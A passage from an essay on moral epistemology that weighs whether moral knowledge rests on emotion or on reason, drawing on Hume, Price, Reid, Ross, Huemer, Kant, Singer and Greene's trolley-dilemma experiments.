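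Not all anger is moral, and Kauppinen illustrates the difference with two driving examples. He is impatient and resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to share his resentment. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to resent the driver too, and he is inclined to blame those who don't. He thinks this expectation makes the emotion moral. It also explains why the wrongness seems to lie in what the driver did and not in Kauppinen's temperament.

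He argues that his account explains two features of moral intuitions that a purely intellectual account leaves puzzling. Moral intuitions feel different from one another, as horror at cruelty differs from contempt for meanness, and they can move us to act. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he has the chance, it doesn't seem right to him, and he lies to the slave-catchers. Readers usually conclude that Huck's discomfort was a better guide than his belief, but they can say so because they already know that slavery was wrong. The same discomfort might have led him to protect a friend who had committed murder.

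An intellectual intuitionist can reply that the emotion merely accompanied Huck's intuition. Kauppinen cautiously answers that even if some moral intuitions are unemotional, others may still consist of emotions and justify beliefs. More boldly, he claims that an act can't seem wrong to someone who feels no disapproval, just as nothing can seem funny to someone with no sense of humour. This claim requires wrongness to be response-dependent, which many intuitionists deny.

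### Brady's objections

Michael Brady thinks the comparison between emotion and perception fails on the most important point, which is how we defend our beliefs. Seeing something is normally reason enough to believe it is there, but if you are afraid of something, you still need to explain why. If someone asks why you think there is a dog outside, you can just say that you saw it. If they ask why you think the bridge is dangerous, "because I'm afraid of it" is a poor answer, and you should mention the rotten planks instead.

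Cowan grants that emotions need reasons and argues that the thesis survives. Your fear of the bridge rests on what you believe about the planks. If you mentioned only the fear, someone would ask why you were afraid, so you mention the planks instead. Cowan also distinguishes between being justified and being able to show it. Most people could give only a circular defence of the claim that everything is identical with itself, but they are still justified in believing it. Similarly, someone who feels guilty about a lie may be unable to explain why lying merits guilt except by repeating that it was wrong. Cowan thinks their belief that it was wrong may still be justified. This seems right, but a person with groundless guilt might give the same answer, so we would need some other way to tell the two apart.

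Brady's other objection starts from the claim that to be dangerous is to merit fear. So if your fear of a dog were evidence that the dog is dangerous, it would also be evidence that your fear is fitting, and the mere fact that you are afraid surely can't show that. The objection also applies to morality if wrong acts are those that merit guilt or blame.

Mitchell (2017), in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, defends the perceptual view against such arguments. He points out that fear normally does present its object as calling for fear, since otherwise frightened people could not make sense of their own reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia builds a reply on this point. The threat the dog poses shows that it is dangerous, and fear may be how you come to appreciate that the threat is a reason for fear. If the dog is harmless, the fear is mistaken, so the fear does not justify itself.

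Cowan answers that an emotion can support a belief without adding any support to itself. He compares this to a judge, who can sentence other people but not herself, and a Catholic priest, who can't hear his own confession. These examples show that some powers work this way, but not that emotions do. His stronger point is that a related puzzle arises for any theory on which experience justifies belief. If a tomato looks red to me and I conclude that it is red, I could then conclude that my eyes were right. That wouldn't test my eyes, but it doesn't follow that I can't learn the colours of things by looking.

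### What emotions rest on

The reply to Brady about reasons creates its own difficulty. Cowan imagines James, who tells colleagues at a work Christmas party intimate details about his partner, knowing she would be horrified. Afterwards he is overcome with guilt. His guilt rests on the belief that he broke her trust. If he had no good grounds for that belief, his guilt could not justify him in thinking he had acted wrongly. So the justification his guilt provides depends on the justification for another belief, and it doesn't look immediate after all.

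Cowan accepts this and revises the thesis. On the revised view, emotions can still be where moral justification begins, though they don't end the demand for reasons altogether. James needs grounds for his factual beliefs about what he said and how his partner would feel about it. According to Cowan, he doesn't need grounds for any moral premise, because his guilt takes him from the facts to the judgment that he did wrong. Ben's indignation at J.'s neighbour would work in the same way. If Ben's factual beliefs are well grounded, his indignation can justify a moral belief that goes beyond them. It would no longer do so if he learned that the neighbour's wife had offered J. lunch, that J. had refused it, and that the rest of the story was just as misleading.

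A critic might object to Cowan's account on two points. First, James feels guilty partly because he is committed to the idea that trust is important in a relationship. Cowan says that this doesn't directly support the claim that James acted wrongly, but "trust is important, and I broke hers" looks quite like the start of an argument. Second, Cowan explains how an emotion could justify the step from fact to value, but not why only an emotion could. Cowan concedes in a note that an unemotional moral judgment might arise just as easily from the same facts and commitments, unless there is something special about the way emotions present things. A rationalist will say that this happens whenever someone calmly sees that a betrayal is wrong.

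Emotions also depend on what we want. You are sad about a broken vase only if you wanted to keep it. This is worrying because desires usually make poor evidence. In an example derived from the philosopher Peter Markie, Willy is a gold prospector who can't yet tell nuggets from yellowish pebbles. He wants gold so badly that a pebble looks like a nugget to him. Most people would say that he isn't justified in believing it is gold, even though he has no particular reason to doubt how it looks. If a desire can undermine the evidence of his eyes, it is natural to suspect that emotions are unreliable evidence too, since they depend on desires to begin with.

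But Willy wants the pebble to be gold, whereas people who are indignant on J.'s behalf needn't want the neighbour to have wronged him. They may simply care about J. Someone with an old grudge against the neighbour is much more like Willy. This removes only part of the worry, because what people care about also affects which wrongs they notice. A man who cares only about his own family may feel nothing when a stranger suffers an injustice.

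A defender could require that the underlying concerns be correct or justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that we then need an account of correct concerns that doesn't rely on emotions, or else emotions can't be the foundation. A coherentist, who thinks attitudes get their support from fitting together, would not mind this. But a defender who adopts coherentism gives up a stopping point for reasons, which was one of the thesis's main attractions.

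Kauppinen accepts that some emotional reactions don't deserve trust. He also accepts a list of warning signs from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which includes partiality, unresolved disagreement and circumstances that tend to produce illusions. Many of these signs are present when we react from our own point of view. Kauppinen thinks that most disappear if we first learn the facts, imagine ourselves in each person's place and put aside our earlier feelings about the people involved, as Hume's common point of view requires.

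Hutcheson had already asked how we could know that our moral sense was working properly, since a sick person may dislike good food. Perhaps we would first need to know by reason what is good. He answered that we don't correct our colour vision that way. In the encyclopedia's version of his answer, we find out in which conditions our eyes work well, then look again. This is sensible, but it assumes that we can identify good conditions without relying on the reactions we are trying to check.

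### Emotions as trained responses

Another approach compares emotions to an expert's trained reactions. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, take their main example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A novice nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable, though the baby was a little lethargic and her temperature had dropped but was still normal. A more experienced nurse noticed that the baby "just looked funny", with mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in big trouble. The baby had an early-stage infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

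The experienced nurse had acquired this ability by repeatedly judging whether a baby was ill and then finding out from independent tests whether she had been right. Her judgments improved over many cases, although she might not have been able to list the cues she was using or state a rule. Psychologists call this implicit learning. Allman and Woodward also describe the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people win or lose money by drawing from several decks of cards, some of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly at the bad decks before they consciously decide to avoid them. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, don't show this response and keep choosing the bad decks, in some cases even after they realise they are losing.

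Allman and Woodward think moral reactions can carry information in a similar way, because emotions respond to what other people intend, feel and are likely to do. These things matter on any plausible moral theory, and the argument doesn't suppose that emotions detect a special property of wrongness. In a well-known example by Bernard Williams, a captain holding twenty prisoners tells a traveller called Jim that he will free nineteen if Jim kills one, and will kill all twenty if Jim refuses. Williams's readers know that the captain will keep his word, but a real Jim would have to ask whether a man prepared to murder twenty people would keep a promise, and whether the captain was trying to draw him into something worse. If Jim had lived among such men, his revulsion at the offer might reflect these dangers before he could list them.

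Railton's *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) draws on neuroscience research to support a similar view, that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly and is not a set of fixed reflexes. His main illustration is a fictional defence lawyer who has strong evidence but gradually senses that she is losing the jury. She gives up her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feelings were based on years of experience in court, though at first she could barely say what they indicated.

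Whether moral feelings can become expert in this way depends on what trains them. Greene (2017) says in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that good intuitions require a representative set of cases to learn from and feedback that matches what we really value. He imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. Every meal is rewarding, so experience will never teach the rat to stop. The nurse had better feedback, because the result of a blood test doesn't depend on what anyone on the ward thinks of the baby.

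Most moral feedback comes from other people's reactions. Lacewing, in *Expert moral intuition and its development*, describes the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's view that children develop moral expertise like other skills, through immersion in examples, practice and constant feedback. This explains well how a child learns to notice that a joke has hurt someone, but it would explain equally well how a slaveholder's child learned to feel outraged when a slave answered back. Railton suggests that empathy can provide the missing feedback, and it might have alerted that child to suffering the adults ignored. But empathy doesn't reveal whether the suffering is justified, since even a fair punishment hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that learning that people disapprove of an act is different from learning that their disapproval is merited.

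Railton agrees that people with narrow or biased experience will have narrow or biased reactions. Greene says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis, and that we give our moral intuitions far too much credit. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give reasons to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it. The expertise model doesn't vindicate moral emotions in general, but it suggests that it is useful to ask what experience shaped a particular one.

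Allman and Woodward consider a standard example in which torturing a terrorist is the only way to find a ticking bomb. The example stipulates that torture will work and that nobody will use it again where it is unjustified, but they suggest that real torture is an unreliable way to get the truth and tends to spread once anyone permits it. Someone's horror at the imagined case may simply carry over from real ones, in which case the example adds nothing. Or it may be a response to the example's special features, which nobody has experienced. They would rather consult people who have suffered torture or lived under governments that used it.

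### Emotion as the start of an inquiry

Even a well-trained reaction can be wrong in a particular case, so Allman and Woodward compare a moral intuition to an alarm bell. The intuition should make us look for features of the situation that would justify it. If we don't find any at first, it is often better to look harder than to dismiss the reaction, because people facing complicated problems tend to focus on one or two considerations and neglect the rest.

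Brady thinks the main role of emotion is to prompt inquiry. An emotion keeps our attention on its object, and as a result, he writes in a passage quoted in a review of *Emotional Insight*, "we feel the need for justification". The inquiry that follows, not the emotion, settles what we should believe. At best, we also learn from it why the act was wrong, which Brady thinks matters more than knowing only that it was.

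He acknowledges that the same need for reasons often leads to biased thinking. Monteleone (2017), in *Attention, Emotion, and Evaluative Understanding*, goes further, arguing that emotional attention does harm on its own and helps only people who also have the right intellectual skills and motives. Ben's indignation may make him go back over the story of the skylight, but he is likely to look for more evidence against the neighbour. He needs some other habit of mind to make him ask whether J. ever hinted that he expected anything in return.

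Brady's proposal fits fear better than indignation. Danger can be understood as a risk of harm, which people can assess without being afraid, so a frightened man who notices the lion's claws and teeth can work out that it is dangerous. Ben's inquiry takes him as far as the lunch for two, the 600 euros and the diving course, but if Hume was right about murder, no list of such facts includes the wrongness of what the neighbour did. Cowan and Kauppinen can say that Ben's indignation, if it survives a fair look at the facts, justifies him in concluding that the neighbour acted wrongly, but that would make the indignation evidence. Brady can deny that it is evidence only if Ben can recognise in some other way that the facts make the neighbour's conduct wrong.

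## The view that moral truths are known by reason

Rationalists think that Ben can recognise that the neighbour did wrong without relying on his indignation, and could in theory do so while feeling nothing. Intellectual intuitionists say he can do this by understanding what gratitude is and seeing that the neighbour owed some. Kantians say he can ask whether the neighbour could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle.

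### Approval as a kind of judgment

Hutcheson thought that approval had to come from a sense because, on Locke's theory, reason never produces a new simple idea. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, replied in 1758 by rejecting Locke's theory. Bedke explains in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that Price agreed that right and wrong are simple ideas, which we must get from some immediate perception. But Price held that the understanding, like the senses, perceives some things immediately. Neither the eye nor the ear can judge both sounds and colours, yet we can compare a sound with a colour and recognise that they are different. Price concluded that ideas such as number and difference come from the understanding, and he thought the ideas of right and wrong did too.

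A sentimentalist could accept this account of number and still think that the idea of wrong comes from feeling. Price appealed to introspection to rule that out. He found it scarcely conceivable that someone who thinks gratitude right "understands nothing, but only receives an impression from sense." But Hume introspected and reported a feeling, so introspection is unlikely to settle the matter. Price could at least explain why Hume found a feeling, because he expected moral insight to bring pleasure or distress, just as finding a proof can bring pleasure that is not part of the proof.

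The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Morals*, takes an intermediate view, that approval is a judgment accompanied by a feeling. When Reid sees someone exert himself nobly in a good cause, he esteems the person and takes pleasure in his conduct. If Reid were convinced that the person had taken a bribe, the esteem and the pleasure would both vanish, so he infers that they depend on his judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid’s Ethics* counts him among the rational intuitionists.

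The bribery example shows that approval depends on a belief, but the belief that changes is a factual one about the man's motives. Hume would also expect the pleasure to vanish, since he thought we need the facts before we can respond properly. Reid has a better argument from what people say. If a friend tells you that a man acted well, you can disagree without giving offence. If she tells you that the man's conduct gave her an agreeable feeling and you deny it, you are calling her a liar. So the two remarks can't mean the same thing. This argument works against anyone who thinks moral claims report the speaker's feelings, but less well against Ayer, who thought they express feelings without reporting them, or against sentimentalists who think an emotion can misrepresent its object.

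Like Roeser, Reid holds that moral approval includes both judgment and feeling. But for Reid the judgment causes the feeling, so the feeling adds nothing to what we know.

### Ross's self-evident duties

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross wrote the most influential list of the moral truths that we are supposed to know by reason. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asks what makes it right to keep a promise, and argues against G. E. Moore's theory that an act is right if it produces more good than any alternative. Ross thinks an ordinary person who keeps a promise is thinking of the past, not the consequences. If keeping the promise would do as much good as helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep it. But he would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident.

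Ross explains both verdicts by saying that we have several "prima facie duties". By this he means features of an act that really count in favour of doing it, though other features may count for more. He admits that the name is unfortunate, because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight. He lists duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return services, see that people get the happiness they merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. If Ross is right about the duty to return services, J.'s work on the skylight gave the neighbour a duty of gratitude, and Anna's principle "no agreement, no debt" is false.

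Ross thinks these duties are self-evident in the way a mathematical axiom is. We come to see them through particular cases, once we are mature enough and have paid enough attention. He says he can't prove to a doubtful reader that promises create claims, and can only ask them to reflect again. He is much less confident about what to do when duties conflict. We must then study the situation until we form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is weightier. So on Ross's view, Ben can know that the favour counted, but he can only have an opinion about whether it obliged the neighbour to pay for a 150-euro diving course.

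The contemporary American philosopher Robert Audi has a reply to the objection that people wouldn't disagree about self-evident truths. He defines a self-evident proposition as a truth that we are justified in believing if we understand it adequately. Such a truth needn't be obvious. One of his examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her grandchild, which may sound false until you think of a woman carrying an embryo for her daughter. A person could also understand a self-evident truth and still doubt it. In *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics*, Audi (2015) presents his version of intuitionism as an advance on Ross's.

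Bedke adds that some moral disagreement doesn't concern self-evident truths. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Two others may agree that, in the footbridge case, saving five lives counts in favour of pushing the man and killing him counts against it, but weigh these considerations differently. Ross never claimed that the weights were self-evident. But Moore understood promises and denied that they count in their own right. He and Ross disagreed about the list itself after both had thought about it for years, which is some reason to doubt that understanding was enough.

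### Intellectual seemings

Many recent intuitionists rely less on self-evidence and more on how things seem. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, gives the example that 2 is less than 3. When you think about this claim, it seems true, and although you need some intelligence to grasp it, you don't derive it from anything else. For Huemer, an intuition is this kind of intellectual appearance.

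Such appearances can mislead. The comprehension axiom of naive set theory seems true but is false. It states that for any well-formed predicate there is a set containing all and only the things to which it applies. The predicate "is red", for example, gives the set of red things. But the predicate "is not a member of itself" gives no set, because a set of all the things that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Huemer observes that most people who consider the axiom find it intuitive, including those who know about the contradiction. He takes this to confirm that an intuition is not a belief.

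Huemer classes intuitions as cognitive because their contents can be true or false, and he classes emotions as non-cognitive. This fits his moral realism, on which torturing puppies is wrong regardless of what anyone feels or believes. To know such a fact, we need a mental state whose function is to represent it accurately. He compares intuition with observation, which is how we know physical facts that don't depend on us. On this view, emotions are not the kind of state that can inform us of moral facts, though they may bias the states that can.

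Huemer contrasts intuition with emotion without arguing for the contrast, and sentimentalists who think indignation presents its object as wrong will reject it. Realism doesn't settle the question either, since Roeser is a realist too.

If moral judgments are purely intellectual, rationalists also need an answer to Hume's argument from motivation. Huemer offers one in *Moral Motivation*, an essay based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*. The belief that the airport train is about to leave doesn't by itself favour getting on or staying off, because you might want to reach the airport or to avoid it. Huemer thinks that Humeans generalise too hastily from beliefs like this one. The belief that going to the airport would be good already favours going, without needing a desire to give it a direction. He adds that people sometimes refrain from what they want to do because they judge it unjust.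 He is right that evaluative beliefs have a direction, but someone can believe that it would be good to get out of bed and still stay there. And when someone does resist temptation, Hume can still attribute it to a calm passion.

### Which intuitions to trust

Intuitionists have a reputation for endorsing whatever their society already believes. Huemer wants to avoid this, because he accepts that culture, evolution, self-interest and emotion can all bias moral intuitions. If he learned that his intuition against incest was a product of cultural or biological programming, he would have an undercutting defeater for it, though no evidence that incest is permissible. He proposes four rules for screening intuitions:

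1. Look for a substantial body of intuitions that fit together, and don't rest much on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that are not widely shared, that are peculiar to your own culture, or that favour your own society's practices over those of others.
3. Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to promote reproductive success, especially if they don't fit with your other intuitions.
4. Distrust intuitions that favour you over other people.

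None of these rules refers to emotion. Huemer discusses it when he compares intuitions at different levels of generality. Concrete intuitions are about specific situations, such as whether to turn the trolley. Mid-level intuitions are about principles like keeping promises or showing gratitude. Abstract intuitions are about very general principles, for instance that the right act is always the one with the best consequences.

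Huemer thinks that concrete and mid-level intuitions are more prone to bias than more abstract ones, partly because we feel more strongly about their subjects. People are shocked by the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable, but not by the claim that a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing, although philosophers have used the second claim to defend infanticide. Evolution and culture also tend to give us fairly specific attitudes. Our society has rules about who may marry whom and how to greet a stranger, but it is hard to say whether it has any view on the general criterion for having a right.

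He is probably right about where the feelings are stronger. But a strong feeling isn't a bias if it is a response to something that matters. The statement about infants may shock us because it shows what the abstract principle would permit. If so, our calmer reaction to the principle is less informed.

Abstract intuitions have a different weakness. We tend to judge a generalisation by the cases that come to mind most easily. Huemer's example is the claim that if X caused Y, then Y would not have happened without X. This sounds right until we consider two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty hadn't fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him anyway. The generalisation loses its appeal because of our intuition about this concrete case, so anyone who ignored concrete intuitions would have trouble finding such errors.

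Huemer thinks mid-level principles have both weaknesses. Anna's "no agreement, no debt" is an example. It sounds right if we think of shops and contracts, and someone who owes a lot of favours has an interest in believing it. Ross's duties are also mid-level, and gratitude is the sort of attitude that might have helped our ancestors survive. Huemer suggests we can guard against overgeneralising by saying only that adultery, for example, is prima facie wrong, but the principle then gives less guidance in unusual cases.

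Huemer most trusts the abstract intuitions he calls formal, which constrain moral theories without evaluating anything as good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B, it must also be better than anything worse than B. Another is that two things alike in every non-evaluative respect must be morally alike. It is hard to see how self-interest or local custom could have produced either belief. Huemer also thinks we can see from the nature of betterness and of moral evaluation why both must be true, so we aren't just generalising from typical cases.

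Huemer cites our reactions to apparent counterexamples as evidence. The philosopher Stuart Rachels imagines a year of intense ecstasy, then two years of slightly lesser pleasure, then four years of pleasure slightly less again, and so on. Each stage seems better than the one before. Yet the last stage, millions of years of barely noticeable pleasure, doesn't seem better than the single year of ecstasy. People find this paradoxical, whereas nobody finds Lefty and Righty paradoxical. Huemer takes the difference to show that we accept transitivity because of an apparent insight. But the contradiction that follows from the comprehension axiom is also called a paradox, Russell's paradox, and that axiom turned out to be false. So our sense of paradox may show how firmly we hold a principle without showing that it is true.

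### What formal principles leave open

Even if formal principles are the most reliable moral intuitions we have, we can't use them to judge any act without adding a substantive moral premise. We can't infer from transitivity that one thing is better than another unless we already accept some comparisons. Anna and Ben can agree that similar cases deserve similar verdicts even if Anna excuses every ungrateful neighbour and Ben condemns them all. In Rachels's example, someone who keeps transitivity must reject one of the comparisons, but transitivity doesn't determine which. Huemer concedes that formal intuitions can't generate a substantive moral system.

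He thinks they can still expose conflicts between our other views. Suppose you are driving two people to hospital and can get them there in time only by running over a child in the road. Most people think this would be wrong, even though more people would survive. Huemer takes such cases to support a weak form of deontology, on which at least one way of harming people is wrong even when it produces a slightly greater benefit for others.

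Suppose one act would lower Maria's welfare by one unit and raise Tom's by two, and another would lower Tom's by one and raise Maria's by two. If both acts harm someone in the forbidden way, each is wrong. But doing both seems permissible, because it leaves Maria and Tom each one unit better off. This conflicts with the formal principle that if doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong, then doing both is wrong.

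That principle can fail. If two drugs are each poisonous alone but cure a patient who takes them together, it is wrong to give either by itself but not wrong to give both. Huemer also offers a more cautious version, which applies only if it is wrong to do A and still wrong to do B given that one does A. A deontologist can answer that harming Tom is no longer wrong when the other act more than compensates him. Huemer allows for this reply and says only that a consequentialist would have a good argument if the reply failed. Even then, the argument would depend on the attractive but substantive moral claim that it is permissible to make two people better off and nobody worse off.

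Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian and intuitionist, thought it self-evident that everyone's good matters equally, and that reason requires us to promote good in general, not just some part of it. These principles rule out favouring yourself, but he still needed claims about what is good to reach utilitarianism.

### Kant's test

Kant tried to derive moral verdicts from a formal requirement. When we act intentionally, we act on a maxim, a principle that specifies what we are doing and for what purpose. Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a law for everyone. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains that a maxim fails this test if we cannot conceive of it as a universal law, or if we can conceive of it as one but cannot will it without contradiction.

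Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will get it by making a false promise to repay." To apply the test, he imagines that everyone in need does this. Lenders would soon learn that such promises are worthless and would laugh at anyone who made one. So in that world he couldn't get money by a false promise, even though that is what he proposes to do.

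John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had found no contradiction here, only consequences that nobody would choose. Korsgaard replies that the contradiction is practical. The man wills to get money by a certain means and also wills a world in which that means would not work. The only result that matters is the defeat of his own purpose, so the argument does not appeal to bad consequences in general. Korsgaard insists that the test must not rely on a notion of rational willing that already has moral content, because Kant could not then use it to show that rational people are moral.

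Kant holds that a false promise leads to a contradiction only when the liar universalises his maxim, which a liar may have no interest in doing. The philosopher Jesse Prinz imagines a knave who admits that it is inconsistent to value himself while treating others badly, but doesn't mind. Kant argues separately, from the nature of a free will, that a rational person must care. Without that argument, the universalisation test can at most show which acts are wrong.

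Blackburn doubts that it can do even this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample of his. Suppose that credit card companies make money only from interest and late fees, and that everyone acts on the maxim "I will pay my credit card bill at the end of every month to avoid interest and fees." The companies would go out of business, and nobody could pay a credit card bill. So the maxim seems to fail, though there is nothing wrong with paying bills on time.

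A Kantian can reply that this misdescribes what careful customers are doing. Their maxim is to meet the terms of the card as cheaply as they can, which seems a fair description of most people who pay on time. If everyone did that, the companies would charge an annual fee, and customers could go on acting on the maxim. But a liar could make a similar move with the maxim "I will make false promises for as long as people believe them." Everyone could adopt that maxim too, and would stop lying once nobody believed them. The Kantian has to explain why only the liar's rewording is an evasion. The obvious difference is that the card company knows what its customers are doing, while the lender doesn't know what the liar is doing. But if we appeal to that difference, we are using the wrongness of deception to choose the maxim, when the test was supposed to establish that deception is wrong.

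Prinz raises the opposite objection, that wrong acts can pass the test. If everyone kicked children whenever they saw them, he points out, the practice of kicking children would not become incoherent. We can fill in the maxim as "I will kick a child whenever I see one, to relieve my frustration." Korsgaard gives a similar example of a mother who kills babies that cry more than average so that she can sleep. Kicking and killing still work when everybody does them because they depend only on the laws of nature, unlike promising, which depends on a convention that collapses if everyone abuses it. The practical reading doesn't help much here, because the kicker would still relieve his frustration.

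The natural reply uses the second part of the test. Perhaps the kicker can conceive of such a world but can't will it, because he needs other people to leave him unharmed if he is to achieve anything. He may answer that he is an adult and that his maxim concerns only children. The Kantian can say that the kicker picks on children because they can't hit back, and that he too will sometimes be weak. This is a good reply, but Korsgaard thinks it gives the wrong kind of duty. Kant introduces the formula in the *Groundwork*, where he connects the second test with broad duties such as helping others, which leave us some choice about when and how much to help. But the duty not to kill a child is strict, and the law may enforce it.

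*A Contradiction of the Right Kind* reports that objections about violence have led many Kantians to rely less on the formula of universal law. Even some of its defenders admit that they can't fully solve the problem, or can do so only by bringing in other principles. In *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, Kleingeld (2023) defends a different reading, on which the question is whether you can simultaneously will, without contradicting yourself, that the maxim be yours and that it be a universal law. On this reading, it matters less that a world of child-kickers is conceivable, but a Kantian must still find something in the kicker's own will that conflicts with the law, without assuming that he cares about children.

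The kicker directly violates Kant's other famous formula, that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Kant thought this formula stated the same law in another way, but it depends on the claim that every person has a worth we must respect, and that claim is hardly formal.

### How understanding could reveal a moral truth

If rationalists need substantive premises, they have to explain how anyone could know one just by understanding it. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" knows that vixens are female, but only because being female is part of what the word means. The claim that we ought to keep promises doesn't seem to be true because of what its words mean. Also, understanding an obvious moral truth isn't always enough to know it. Sarah McGrath, a contemporary philosopher, gives the example that encouraging children to smoke is wrong. Someone who didn't know what smoking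 does could fully understand this claim and have no reason to believe it.

Audi answers that one concept can contain another even when the two are not connected by definition. For example, if burning a man with a red-hot poker would cause him excruciating pain, that is a reason not to do it. Audi thinks we can see this by reflecting on what pain is and what a moral reason is. The example is persuasive because it is hard to imagine what further evidence anyone could want.

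Bedke objects that this implies too many people fail to grasp the concepts involved. Someone might understand the concepts of pain and of a reason, reflect carefully and still conclude that other people's pain gives him no reason to do anything. He would be badly mistaken, but he wouldn't be misunderstanding a concept, as someone who thought vixens were male would be.

John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau avoid this objection by taking the insight to be about the nature of the act rather than our concepts. Following Price, they hold that we can see what is essential to certain kinds of action, for example that there is always strong moral reason to protect one's children from lethal danger. A person could then have all the right concepts and still fail to see what is essential to the act, much as people had a concept of water long before they knew its chemistry. But chemists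 learned what water is by experiment, while the intuitionist relies on thought alone.

The usual defence compares moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge. Numbers have no causal effect on us, yet we know that 2 is less than 3. Huemer suggests that in both cases we grasp abstract objects and the relations between them. This is a fair reply to the objection that all knowledge requires causal contact, but it doesn't establish that we have the same ability in ethics, where there is much less agreement and nothing comparable to proof for settling disputes.

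A sentimentalist may also say that the poker example persuades us only because we wince at it. The rationalist can accept that someone who had never been in pain wouldn't fully understand the word "excruciating", but still hold that anyone who does understand it needs no further feeling to see that such pain counts against burning someone. This seems to me the intuitionist's best case. The same reply is much less convincing for Ross's duty of gratitude, because Anna appears to understand what a favour is as well as Ben does and still thinks that it creates no debt.

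## The case for discounting emotional reactions

Huemer distrusts intuitions about concrete cases partly because people have strong feelings about such cases. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) goes further, arguing that psychologists can now explain where some of these feelings come from, and that the explanation gives us reason to stop treating them as evidence. His main example is the pair of trolley cases. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify turning the trolley but not pushing the man, and Singer thinks there is very probably no such principle.

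He relies on experiments by Joshua Greene, a psychologist trained in philosophy, who has drawn similar conclusions from them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reject pushing the man because the thought of it arouses a strong negative emotion. They accept turning the trolley because the thought of it arouses much less.
2. This emotion responds to how close and physical the harm is.
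3. It makes no moral difference whether someone causes a death at close quarters or from a distance.
4. So the fact that people react differently to the two cases gives us no reason to think that they differ morally.
5. Once we set these reactions aside, we should decide by thinking about the consequences. One death is less bad than five, so we should save the five in both cases.

Singer adds an evolutionary explanation of the emotion. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or a stone. He thinks we inherited immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence. People have been able to kill by throwing a railway switch for only a century or two, far too short a time to affect what we inherit. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was already possible a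 million years ago. He concludes only that we can explain the reaction without supposing that it detects anything morally significant. He doesn't claim that whatever evolved is good, or that it is bad.

The obvious Kantian reply is that pushing the man uses him merely as a means. Singer answers with a version of the case in which the side track loops back towards the five, and a very large man lying on the loop will stop the trolley with his body. Diverting the trolley uses him to save the others, yet most people still think it right. Singer takes such failures to match a principle to our reactions to suggest that they don't follow any defensible one. But our reactions might follow more than one principle, since people could care both about using someone as a means and about attacking him directly.

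Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, expressed a similar attitude in online essays in 2008 with the slogan "shut up and multiply". In one of his examples, you can either save 400 people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, 50 more than the certain option, but many people prefer the certainty. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who refuses the gamble because certainty feels better is putting their own comfort ahead of those 50 lives. He also has in mind scope neglect, the tendency of our feelings to change very little as the number of victims grows.

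Yudkowsky applies the slogan only to decisions where lives are at stake, and is happy to value music, for example, in more complicated ways. He also doesn't take it to mean that anyone should push the man. He accepts that killing one to save five would be right for beings who could be certain of the facts and whom power did not corrupt, but he doesn't extend this to humans, who too easily convince themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good. Singer is less cautious about the act, though he says we might still decide not to praise people who are capable of it, in case they push strangers off high places when doing so doesn't save lives overall.

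### Greene's experiments

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the first study by Greene and his colleagues, published in 2001. Nine people read dilemmas inside a brain scanner, and nine others later did the same with a revised set. Each group considered 19 "impersonal" moral dilemmas, either 14 or 22 "personal" ones, and 20 non-moral choices, such as whether to steer a harvesting machine towards twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten. Participants had up to 46 seconds to read each case and press a button to say whether the proposed action was appropriate.

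A dilemma counted as personal if the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. Greene summed up this test as "me hurt you". Pushing the man meets it, but steering the trolley onto another track does not.

Greene predicted that the personal dilemmas would produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. He also predicted that people would be slow to approve of a personal harm, because they would have to overcome an emotional reaction first. The results seemed to support both predictions. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, among other areas, while the impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with working memory. People took 6.8 seconds on average to judge a personal harm appropriate,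 compared with 5.0 seconds to judge it inappropriate.

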